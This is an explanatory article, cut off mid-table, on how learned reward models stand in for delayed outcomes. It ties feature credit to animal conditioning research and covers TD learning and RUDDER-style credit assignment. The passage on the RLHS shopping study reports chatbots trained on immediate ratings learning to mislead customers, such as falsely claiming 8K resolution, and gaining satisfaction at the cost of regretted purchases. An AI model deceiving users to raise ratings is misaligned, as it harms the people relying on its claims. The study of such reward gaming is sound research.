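# Learned reward models for delayed outcomes: how proxy values form, generalise and penalise associated responses

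## Why a learned score is used in place of the outcome

A reward model is a trained model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use these scores to train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the responses that scored highly. Ideally the score would reflect the outcome that training is meant to bring about, such as a patient's survival or what a student still knows at the end of the year. Such outcomes are seldom known in time to train on, and some are never observed. The score then serves as a proxy, a measure used in place of the outcome because it is available earlier or more cheaply.

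For example, a tutor has succeeded if the student can later pass an exam alone, but the exam may be months away. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small open language model to write the tutor's next line in dialogues about school mathematics. They had no exam results, so they used a second model to estimate the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. Given one turn that the student gets right and one that the student gets wrong, this second model gives the first a higher chance about three times in four (an AUC of 0.76). For each turn, they gathered candidate lines from human tutors and three language models. They scored each candidate half on predicted correctness and half on a teaching rubric applied by GPT-4o, then trained the tutor model to prefer the higher-scoring line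 in pairs whose scores clearly differed.

After the last stage of training, the predicted chance of a correct next answer averaged 0.65, up from 0.47 before that stage and compared with 0.45 for the human tutors' lines. One exchange suggests where the gain came from. A student makes a mistake while working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. The human tutor's line, a short reminder of the cost and an invitation to try again, scored 0.33. The trained tutor asked what 50 divided by 2 is, which scored 0.84. That may be good teaching, and the rubric score stayed high, but a student can halve 50 without learning anything about profit, and the forecast covers only the next answer. The 0.65 is also not independent evidence, because the same predictor supplied both the training signal and the grade, and GPT-3.5 played the students in the dialogues.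 Two human annotators ranked the trained tutor's lines best on average, though their rankings barely agreed with each other. Scarlatos and colleagues leave real students and later assessments to future work.

Collecting the real outcome takes far more effort than computing a learned score. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools that ended with a written exam taken without devices. Half the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem using a running estimate of what the student knew. Among the 770 students analysed, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with nearly all of the gain among beginners. The standard error was about 0.07, so a five-month trial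 with this many students was just enough to detect a difference between the two ways of ordering problems. A tutor that learned from exam scores alone would need a result like this for thousands of individual lines of dialogue. The algorithm in the course also had to choose problems before exam scores were available, so it used an estimate based on problem attempts, code edits and conversations with a chatbot. The exam results established that this proxy served its purpose in the course.

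An earlier test is not a reliable substitute for a later one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without, then tested them unaided immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores on both tests, but by less on the second. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them, so a reward model fitted to the immediate test would probably have rewarded both uses. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) makes the same point more generally, using the example of cramming, which can produce a high mark but little lasting learning.

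### Late outcomes and hidden ones

Some outcomes, such as exam results, arrive late, but others are never observed. Nobody records whether advice left a user better off than no advice would have, and few people can tell whether a long technical answer is right. This limits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of responses as its training signal. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), RLHF works only for tasks that humans can reliably judge, unless the people judging have assistance.

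Some outcomes can be observed only with special equipment, heavy computation or experiments. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) mentions robots that fold clothes or open doors, whose training reward depends on thermal cameras and motion sensors that may be missing where the robot later works. It also cites molecular design, where a single reward can require a heavy simulation or a laboratory experiment.

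In practice, these situations differ in how much a developer can check. When an outcome is late or costly, old records pair actions with results, and the developer can fit a reward model to some of the records and test it on the rest. In the other situation, no true reward exists even during training, and the model has to infer one from demonstrations or preferences. Vamplew and Foale call this the harder situation and say that most work on reward models belongs to it. A developer can test such a model only against more human judgements, which may err in the same direction as the first ones.

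### The training loop

The procedure is much the same either way. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to the influence of a research idea, which takes years to appear and which they measured by citations.

Tong and colleagues first collected examples with known results. From 2.1 million papers, they formed 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and labelled the paper in each pair that had drawn markedly more citations. Where no such records exist, developers ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt. Tong and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict, from two titles and abstracts, which paper had more citations. The version they later used was right on 77% of held-out pairs, against 58% before training.

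Next, the policy, which is the model the developers want to improve, writes new responses for the reward model to score. Here the policy wrote several follow-up ideas for each of 4,000 recent papers. The judge compared every pair of ideas for the same paper, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. An algorithm then updates the policy by raising the probability of responses that scored above their group's average and lowering the probability of the rest, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Writing, scoring and updating repeat many times.

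Once the reward model has been fitted, training no longer uses the outcome. The policy's ideas have no citations because they exist only as titles and abstracts in an experiment, so Tong and colleagues had three large language models compare them with ideas from the same policy before training. The trained policy won 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from an ordinary language model with no training on citations, the resulting policy still won 73% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the citation data and may reflect what language models in general rate highly. Long training against a proxy also risks overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true outcome worsens.

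Chatbot reward models are usually trained on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of texts. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that companies and outsiders scrutinise the finished language model heavily, but developers have rarely released or rigorously evaluated the reward model used to train it.

### Two ways to fit the score

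If every past response carries a recorded outcome z, such as an exam mark, the natural objective is squared error. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that, on average over the records, it makes this quantity as small as possible:

(r(x, y) − z)²

A score fitted in this way has the same units as the outcome. When the model cannot distinguish between cases, it learns to score them all at their average outcome, which may be unlike any of the individual outcomes. In a small example from Vamplew and Foale, an action gives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4) on two objectives with equal probability, and the reward model learns (2, 2), a reward that never occurs.

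Often there is no mark to record, only a choice between two responses. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out in full. It assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

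The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives one explanation of fractions a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the first explanation. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly fitting raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. It is 0.31 when the rater prefers the first explanation and 0.69 when the rater prefers the second, so the second choice leads to a larger correction.

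Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have given the same figures, because the lead is still 0.8. A score learned from pairs therefore has no natural zero and no unit, and a lead of 0.8 cannot be converted into exam marks. The strength of a preference is usually lost too, since most developers reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert reports that Llama 2's developers added a margin to the loss for stronger preferences, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

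### Whole responses, single steps and value functions

The usual reward model gives one score to a complete response. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and its training data need a label for every step. If a six-line solution to an equation has a mistake in line three, the usual reward model gives the whole solution a low score, while a process reward model gives line three a low score and can still give the first two lines high scores. Lambert cautions that the labels record whether a step is correct, which is not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path.

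A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a given point if the policy carries on as it usually does. Nothing has gone wrong by line two of the same solution, so that step deserves a good score, but the value there may be low if the policy often makes a mistake on line three. Developers fit value functions by regression on the policy's own responses while it trains, and the estimates change as the policy does. A common method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate toward the one after it. A reward model's labels are normally fixed before the policy trains.

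Lambert and colleagues quote the reinforcement learning researchers Singh, Lewis and Barto, who describe systems with value functions as ones in which "predictors of primary rewards act as rewards themselves". The same is true of a learned reward model, which is trained to predict the outcome and then used to train the policy as if its predictions were the outcome.

### Preference as a proxy for later results

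Someone who prefers one piece of advice to another is mostly guessing how each would turn out for a person who followed it, unlike a reader choosing between two poems, whose preference may be the only outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop to measure the gap between the guess and the result. The chatbot sees a table of product features that the customer cannot see. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks questions, decides whether to buy, and rates the service. The true result is scored as −1 for a purchase that misses the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable item.

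Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated result of the purchase. They then tested both on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
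|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly equal first ratings. For the one trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with how the purchase turned out. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that raters who cannot see the result must predict it, and the chatbot's words influence their prediction. A false claim of 8K resolution can please a customer as much as a true one, and training on the customer's satisfaction rewards both.

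The size of the gap may not carry over to real customers, because a language model supplied the ratings used in training and the experimenters assigned the shoppers their requirements. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss, because people gave the ratings in the table. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises the same worry about RLHF in general, that a single judgement at the time of the interaction can be incomplete or even misleading when consequences come late. A reward model fitted to such judgements predicts a rater's preference, which is itself only a prediction of the outcome.

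Neither fitting formula contains a term for why a response did well. If the tutoring dialogues with good results happened to contain many short questions, the fitted score may favour short questions whether or not they helped anyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that current methods often learn correlates of human feedback and miss its causes. This raises two questions. The first is how a feature (any property of a response that the reward model can detect) gains value by appearing alongside an outcome. The second is whether that value still holds on new inputs, such as when the tutor works with adult learners or the policy has come to write only short questions. A feature can also lose value through the same process. If students who gave up had often just read the words "let's go back a step", a tutor trained on the score might learn to avoid this harmless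 phrase because it had accompanied failure.

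## How a feature gains value by occurring with an outcome

The simplest reward model gives each feature a number, called its weight, and scores a response by adding up the weights of the features it contains. Real reward models are neural networks and do much more, but with a plain sum we can work out by hand how a harmless phrase such as "let's go back a step" comes to lower a score.

### The update for a linear score

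Let xᵢ be 1 if a response contains feature i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight of that feature. The score is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

For a response with outcome z, fitting reduces the squared error (z − r)² by moving each weight a small distance down the slope. The slope with respect to wᵢ is −2xᵢ(z − r), since changing wᵢ changes the score only when the feature is present. If the step size η includes the constant 2, each weight changes by

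Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (z − r)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome minus the score. The update changes the value of every feature in the response by the same amount, proportional to that error, and leaves the values of absent features unchanged.

Suppose a tutor's line contains a short question and a word of praise, and the student later passes the exam (z = 1). All weights start at zero and η is 0.1. The error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.1. A second such line with the same outcome scores 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and both weights rise to 0.18. If the two features always occur together in successful lines, each weight approaches 0.5, where the score equals the outcome and the weights stop changing. Praise ends up with half the value even if it did not help the student.

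Choices between pairs of responses lead to a similar update. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each weight changes by η(1 − P) times the difference in the feature's value between the two responses (chosen minus rejected). P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, so 1 − P serves as the prediction error. Features that both responses contain cancel out, so the weight of a topic word that the prompt brings into both answers doesn't change. A word that appears only in the rejected answer loses weight, along with whatever made the rater reject that answer.

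### The same rule in animal learning

Psychologists reached this rule through experiments on conditioning, in which an animal learns that a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, comes before food or a shock. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed it as an account of how much the animal learns on each trial. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give the change in the associative strength of a stimulus A as

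ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_total)

Associative strength corresponds to the weight. The size of the food or shock sets λ, which corresponds to the outcome, and V_total is the summed strength of all the stimuli present. The learning rate α depends on how noticeable the stimulus is, and β depends on the kind of food or shock. When all stimuli are equally noticeable, the rule is the same as the update above. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter on how brains predict reward, derives it the same way, by gradient descent on squared error. Engineers know it as the Widrow-Hoff or delta rule. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that equivalence to the animal model became a benchmark for connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks.

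Earlier theories compared the outcome with the strength of one stimulus at a time. Rescorla and Wagner compared it with the summed strength of all the stimuli present, so what an animal learns about one stimulus depends on the others that accompany it. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, had already reported experiments that show this. He trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then turned on a light, a noise or both for three minutes and followed each presentation with a brief shock. Rats that have learned to expect the shock press less during the signal. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. The ratio is 0.50 if the signal has no effect and 0 if it stops all pressing. The table shows the median ratio when the light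 later came on alone.

| Training before the test | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then light and noise together with a stronger shock, 8 trials | 0.14 |

Eight trials with the light and noise together normally made rats stop nearly all pressing when the light came on. Rats first trained with the noise went through the same eight trials but still pressed during the light about as much as rats that had never seen it before a shock. Psychologists call this blocking. Under the rule, the noise already had a weight near 1 when the light first appeared, so the score matched the outcome and left no error to give the light any weight. Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light was introduced created a new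 error, which gave the light value. When the shock was 4 milliamperes throughout training, most of the blocking remained, with a ratio of 0.36.

Blocking was not quite complete. When Kamin later trained blocked rats with the light alone, they learned somewhat faster than rats new to the light. A single earlier trial with both signals sped up this learning as much as eight did. That fits a prediction error that is small on the first joint trial and close to zero afterwards, but there are other explanations, such as animals ceasing to attend to signals that add no information. Pearce and Bouton cite evidence for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has more than one cause.

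Two signals can also compete when both are new, an effect called overshadowing. After eight trials with the light and a faint noise together, the light alone gave a ratio of 0.03 and the noise alone gave 0.42. The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this through the learning rate α. If the light learns four times as fast as the noise, it has four-fifths of the total strength by the time the error reaches zero. A linear score behaves similarly when features vary in size instead of being 0 or 1. A feature with the value 2 comes to contribute four times as much to the score as a feature with the value 1 that occurs alongside it, because a feature's value affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight changes the score. A conspicuous topic word could therefore receive most of a penalty that a subtler property caused.

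The rule fits one of Kamin's results less easily. When the stronger shock was used from the start, overshadowing disappeared, and either signal alone stopped nearly all pressing. Under the rule, the noise gains the same share of the fear whatever the shock's strength, so the rule can explain this result only if even a small share of a strong fear is enough to stop a rat pressing.

A feature can lose value without any bad outcome. Suppose short questions and praise have each reached a weight of 1 in separate successful lines. A line that contains both scores 2. The student passes, but a pass is still worth only 1, so the error is −1 and both weights fall. Animals show the same loss, which *Learning to predict* describes as overexpectation.

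A feature's value also depends on how often the outcome occurs without it. In an experiment by Rescorla, the chance of a shock during a tone was 0.4 for every group of rats, while the chance without the tone was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the group, according to lecture slides from Florida State University. Technology Networks' *Robert Rescorla* recounts that rats did not learn to fear the tone when shocks were equally likely without it, although they had experienced as many shocks during the tone as the other groups. The rule gives this result if the test chamber is treated as a feature that is always present. The chamber's weight settles at the rate of shocks without the tone, and the tone's weight at the difference between the two rates, which is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0. In a reward model, the intercept, a constant added to every score, plays the same role as the chamber.

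### A harmful instruction and a harmless word

Suppose a developer has fifty harmful responses labelled −1. Each contains instructions for poisoning someone (H) and the word "poison" (T). The developer also has k harmless responses labelled 0, such as advice on keeping a dog away from rat poison, which contain T without H. The score has no intercept. Fitting minimises the total squared error plus a ridge penalty, which is five times the sum of the squared weights and discourages large weights:

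50(w_H + w_T + 1)² + k w_T² + 5(w_H² + w_T²)

At the minimum, the slope is zero for both weights:

50(w_H + w_T + 1) + 5w_H = 0

50(w_H + w_T + 1) + (k + 5)w_T = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5w_H = (k + 5)w_T, and substituting this back gives w_T = −50/(105 + 11k).

| Harmless responses with T (k) | Weight on T | Weight on H | Score of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.95 |
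| 5 | −0.31 | −0.63 | −0.94 |
| 20 | −0.15 | −0.77 | −0.92 |
| 50 | −0.08 | −0.84 | −0.92 |

When k is 0, the data don't separate the instructions from the word, and the ridge penalty is smallest when the two have equal weights. The advice about the dog then scores −0.48, half the penalty for the poisoning instructions. Each harmless response that contains T produces an error in the other direction and moves the weight on T back towards zero. This makes the error on the next harmful response larger, which lowers both weights again. Over many such steps, the negative weight moves from T to H.

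The ridge penalty has exactly the same effect as adding ten responses labelled 0, five with H alone and five with T alone. When k is 20, there are in effect twenty-five harmless examples of T and five of H, so H gets five times the weight of T. Without the penalty, even one harmless example containing T would bring T's weight to zero if fitting ran for long enough.

Harmless responses without T do not change the weights in this model. They contain neither feature, so they score 0 whatever the weights are, and since their label is also 0, there is no error to learn from. The developer could add a million recipes and travel plans, and the word "poison" would still lower a response's score by 0.48. Adding an intercept does not raise the score of a response containing T alone. With fifty harmful responses, fifty harmless ones that contain neither feature and no penalty on the intercept, the best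 fit gives −0.45 to each feature and −0.05 to the intercept, so a response containing T alone scores −0.50.

A developer who tested only on harmful responses would see almost no difference between the four rows, although the weight on T varies sixfold. The difference appears only in harmless responses that contain the word. Adding such responses to the training data is also the remedy that follows from the model, and researchers have tried it on refusals, using harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

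### Why value spreads to similar responses

The update also determines how learning from one response affects another. If training changes the weights after response x, the score of a different response x′ changes by

η(z − r)(x · x′)

where x · x′ is the number of features that the two responses share. A response with no shared features keeps its old score. Kamin's light and noise behaved in this way when he trained them separately, since rats that had learned about one learned about the other no faster than untrained rats.

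Most stimuli have more in common than a light and a noise do. In a 1956 experiment, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish taught pigeons to peck a key lit in one colour for food, then showed them other colours without giving food. The pigeons pecked most at the training colour and less at colours further from it in wavelength. The resulting curve is called a generalisation gradient. A linear model reproduces its general shape if each colour activates several detectors and neighbouring colours share some of them. Suppose each colour activates three adjacent detectors, and each step along the spectrum replaces one of them. Training gives each of the training colour's three detectors a weight of one-third. A colour one step away then scores two-thirds, a colour two steps away scores one-third, and colours further away score zero.

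The same arithmetic applies to text, although the relevant features are harder to list. A penalty learned from poisoning instructions would most affect other responses that share many features with them, such as a toxicology lecture or the plot of a detective novel, and would barely affect a soup recipe.

However, counting shared features misses the effects of combining them. After sixteen trials with the noise, 153 of Kamin's rats had a median ratio of 0.02. When the light was first added to the noise, the ratio rose to 0.15, before the rats could have learned from any new outcome. A linear model predicts no change, because a new feature has a weight of zero. Pearce and Bouton review configural theories, which treat a combination of stimuli as more than its parts. Combinations matter in language too, since "poison" contributes something different to "poison his drink" and to "poison control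 centre".

### Tokens as learned rewards

A signal that predicts reward can become something an animal will work for, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. A signal that predicts harm can become a conditioned punisher, which makes an animal less likely to repeat the action that produced it.

The best-known demonstration is John Wolfe's work with chimpanzees at Yale, published in 1936. According to an account in *Natural History* magazine, Wolfe built a machine that gave a chimpanzee one grape each time it lifted a weighted handle. Once the chimpanzees had learned to use it, the machine gave white poker chips instead, which they could later exchange for one grape each. They worked for the chips as readily as for the grapes and lifted very heavy weights to get them. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's study and two later ones as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token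 much as they respond to the food it stands for.

A poker chip is useful to a chimpanzee only for exchange, so its value had to come from the exchange. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* describes tokens as objects that acquire value through arbitrary associations with what the animal receives for them. It also notes that in the first study of capuchin monkeys, only the females could use different tokens to get better or worse food, and then only to a degree. In other experiments, monkeys failed to use tokens at all or to plan ahead with them.

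Staff in hospitals and schools have used the same principle in token economies, where patients or pupils earn points for particular behaviour and later exchange them for goods or privileges. The points bridge the delay before the real reward, much as a reward model's score does in training. Some programmes also take points away for disruptive behaviour, which can deter only people who already value the points. *Token Reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2009) reviews this kind of aversive control as well as the use of tokens as rewards. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that classroom programmes have large average effects, but cites a review in which only 18 of 96 published studies described all the main parts of their procedure, so it is hard to tell which features of a token economy make it work.

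Kamin's experiments are weaker evidence about conditioned punishers. The noise stopped his rats from pressing, but it came on regardless of what they did, which he notes is not punishment. The experiments do show that a harmless signal can suppress behaviour that still earns food. Value can also pass from one signal to an earlier one through second-order conditioning, even if the earlier signal never occurs directly before food or shock.

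### Where the comparison with neural reward models fails

A neural reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so its features are far from neutral before it sees any outcome, whereas a rat has almost no expectation about a noise it has never heard. The language model also represents related words in similar ways, so a penalty learned from "poison" can apply to "toxin" even if "toxin" never appeared in the reward data.

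Training changes these representations as well. The last layer of a typical reward model is still a weighted sum, and under squared error the update above holds exactly for its weights. But the inputs to that layer are numbers that the rest of the network computes from the text, and fitting usually adjusts that computation too. For a small step, the change in another response's score is approximately

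η(z − r)(g · g′)

where g lists how strongly each adjustable number in the network affects the first score, and g′ does the same for the second. This overlap replaces the count of shared features. It changes as training goes on, and a developer cannot work it out from the wording of the two responses.

The calculation with H and T is therefore less certain for a neural network. The network may represent "poison" so differently in a threat and in a safety leaflet that the leaflet receives little of the penalty. Or it may learn a broad feature for dangerous-sounding topics and penalise words that the harmful responses never contained. Harmless responses without T can also change the score of T, because they share parts of the network with responses that contain it. Whether they reduce the penalty depends on the model and the data.

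Kamin's rats learned from one trial at a time, and blocking depended on the rats being trained with the noise alone first. Developers usually shuffle their data and fit the model to many examples at once. If the records contain both noise alone and noise with light, and shock always follows, the best linear fit gives all the weight to the noise, whatever the order of the records. The Rescorla-Wagner rule changes a signal's weight only when that signal is present, so later training with the noise alone cannot reduce the light's weight. Yet *Learning to predict* reports that animals respond less to the absent signal after such training, an effect called backward blocking. In this respect, a fit to the whole data set matches the animals' behaviour more closely than the rule does.

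The animal evidence on order is mixed. After the noise had blocked rats from learning that the light predicted a shock, Kamin taught them that the noise no longer meant a shock, but the light remained blocked. *Learning to predict* cites a 1999 experiment in which similar training removed the block.

Pretraining reintroduces an order to learning because it always comes before training on the reward data. If a language model can already recognise harmful instructions, early reward updates may attach most of the penalty to those instructions, leaving little error to penalise the topic word. This would be a useful form of blocking, but it is only a conjecture. A model that recognises topics more easily than intentions could instead attach most of the penalty to the topic word.

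### Predicting an outcome and causing it

In Kamin's experiments, the equipment delivered shocks on a schedule, and the light and noise preceded the shocks without causing them. A reliable prediction is still useful to a rat that cannot prevent the shock. For Wolfe's chimpanzees, by contrast, handing over a chip did bring a grape.

A developer who trains a policy on a learned score needs features that cause the outcome, because the policy will produce more of whatever scores well. A feature is a cause if the outcome changes when the policy adds it and leaves everything else alone. A weight fitted to past records instead measures how outcomes differed between responses with and without the feature, after allowing for the other features in the model.

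Suppose a tutoring company has records of 200 students. The 100 attentive students all passed, and the 100 distracted students all failed. Tutors gave short questions to 80 of the attentive students and 20 of the distracted ones, perhaps because attentive students answer quickly and invite another question. Among the students who received short questions, 80% passed, compared with 20% of the rest. A linear score with an intercept and no other features gives short questions a weight of 0.6, although the questions had no effect on who passed.

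If the transcripts show which students were attentive, the model can use attentiveness as a feature and predict every result correctly with a weight of zero on short questions. Harmless responses help in the same way in the example with H and T, where the true source of the harm is already among the features and the extra data separate it from the word. If the transcripts don't show attentiveness, the weight will stay at 0.6 however many records of the same kind are added, and the model would pass any test on held-out records from the same tutors. To find the true effect, the company would have to choose at random which students receive short questions. About half of each group would then pass, and the weight would fall to around zero.

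## Spreading a late outcome over the steps before it

A tutor may write hundreds of lines before a student sits the exam, and the exam produces one mark. Credit assignment means deciding how much each line contributed to that mark. The linear score in the previous section cannot be used to decide this, because it treats a response as a set of features with no order, but in a dialogue an early explanation may be the reason a later question goes well.

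A common rule gives an action less credit the further it lies from the outcome, so the tutor's "good luck tomorrow" might receive more credit than anything the tutor said earlier. Schubert (2022), in the master's thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, describes how unrelated events shortly before a reward can receive credit, and how correct steps can receive blame when a later wrong step spoils the task.

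### Passing value back one step at a time

Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps a value for every state, meaning the situation at one step, and corrects it as soon as the next state appears:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and r is any reward received between them. The step size is α, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The term in brackets is a prediction error like the one in the delta rule, but it uses the reward plus the next state's discounted value in place of the final outcome.

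Suppose a lesson has three stages, A, B and C, and the student always passes a test after C, which gives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards, every value starts at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

| After lesson | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Only C gains value in the first lesson, because only C leads directly to the reward. B then gains value from C, and A later gains value from B.

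The main alternative, the Monte Carlo method, moves each state's value toward the total reward that followed it. All three stages would gain value in the first lesson. But a real exam result also depends on sleep, luck and other lessons, so these estimates vary widely. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that delay makes both methods' problems worse. The number of updates TD learning needs to correct its early estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the reward, and so can the number of Monte Carlo estimates that one delayed reward makes noisier.

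### Signals that gain value from other signals

Second-order conditioning is the same kind of transfer in animals. An experimenter pairs a bell with food, then pairs a light with the bell without giving food, and finally shows the light alone. Animals, including honeybees, respond to such second-order signals.

The TD formula produces this result. If the bell has a value of 1 and α is 0.5, pairing the light with the bell once raises the light's value from 0 to 0.5. The same trial lowers the bell's value to 0.5, because no food followed. After two more trials, the light's value is 0.38 and the bell's is 0.13, so the light's value fades unless food returns.

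The formula fits another result less well. In a 2006 experiment on fear, Jacek Debiec and colleagues presented the first-order signal without the shock until animals stopped fearing the signal, and their fear of the second-order signal weakened too. In a simple table of TD values, the second-order signal would keep its value until the first-order signal followed it again. The animals may have linked the second-order signal to a memory of the first-order signal instead of giving it its own value.

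According to Edmund Fantino's 1969 delay reduction hypothesis, a signal's strength as a reward in its own right depends on how much its arrival shortens the expected wait for food. Suppose food comes, on average, 60 seconds after a trial starts. One signal appears with 10 seconds left and another with 40 seconds left, so they shorten the wait by 50 and 20 seconds. The hypothesis predicts that an animal will make 50/70 of its choices, or 71%, for the first signal. A signal that leaves the expected wait unchanged has no strength as a reward, even if food always follows it.

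### Rewarding a change in the prediction

RUDDER also rewards a change in what to expect. The method trains a sequence model, a network that reads an episode one step at a time and remembers what came before, on episodes whose outcomes are already known. After each step t, the model gives a prediction pₜ of the final outcome z. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes a simple version of the loss, which in this notation is

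(p_T − z)² + λ × the average of (pₜ − z)² over all steps

The first term concerns the prediction after the last step, T. The second, with a weight λ, pushes the model to recognise a decisive step when it happens, before a later step makes the result obvious. The reward for each step is then the change in the prediction:

rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁, with p₀ = 0

Suppose the model reads a lesson that ends in a pass, worth 1.

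| Step | Prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor sets a problem on fractions | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The student reads it aloud | 0.20 | 0 |
| The tutor draws a diagram that exposes a mistake | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The tutor tells an unrelated story | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| The student solves a new problem alone | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The rewards sum to 1, because every prediction except the last cancels out. The first step's 0.20 is a poor measure of that step's contribution, since it includes the general chance of passing. If the last prediction had been 0.90, RUDDER would have added a final reward of 0.10 to make the total equal the true outcome.

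If the predictions are exactly right for the current policy, the rewards still to come after any step average zero. A learner can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone, which is much easier than estimating everything that might follow. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution with zero expected future reward optimal.

A sequence model can predict outcomes well and still credit the wrong steps. The last line of a lesson may reveal everything the student has learned, so a model could predict the result from that line without using the diagram that produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. To discourage it, they give the model the differences between consecutive states, which carry less information about earlier events.

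In the Trace-Back task, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair loses the agent 50 points immediately and earns it 150 at the end, while any other pair earns it 50 immediately. RUDDER took about 1,050 episodes on average to reach 90% of the best possible return. Q(λ), a form of TD learning that passes value back over several steps at a time, took about 187,000.

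The results on 52 Atari video games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with and without RUDDER. The final score was higher with RUDDER in 29 games and without it in 23. In Bowling, where rewards come only at the end of an episode, RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192. In Enduro, a racing game, it lowered the score from 2,201 to 1,339. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most of the failures to the sequence model, including explaining away in Double Dunk and rewards for irrelevant events in Hero.

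### Credit inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models have the same difficulty because they write a long chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens (word pieces), before an answer that a program can check. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at a question and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so a wrong answer also penalises the correct lines before it.

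*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with RUDDER, adapts RUDDER to this setting and uses the reasoning model itself in place of a separate sequence model. It first splits the chain at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces in which the model had little uncertainty about the next token. At each remaining boundary, it calculates the probability the model would assign to the correct answer, and to a reference solution, if the chain stopped there. A segment earns credit for the rise in these two probabilities. The method doesn't need to generate new text, because the model only evaluates answers and solutions already in the dataset.

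Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters for 500 steps with each method. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each test.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
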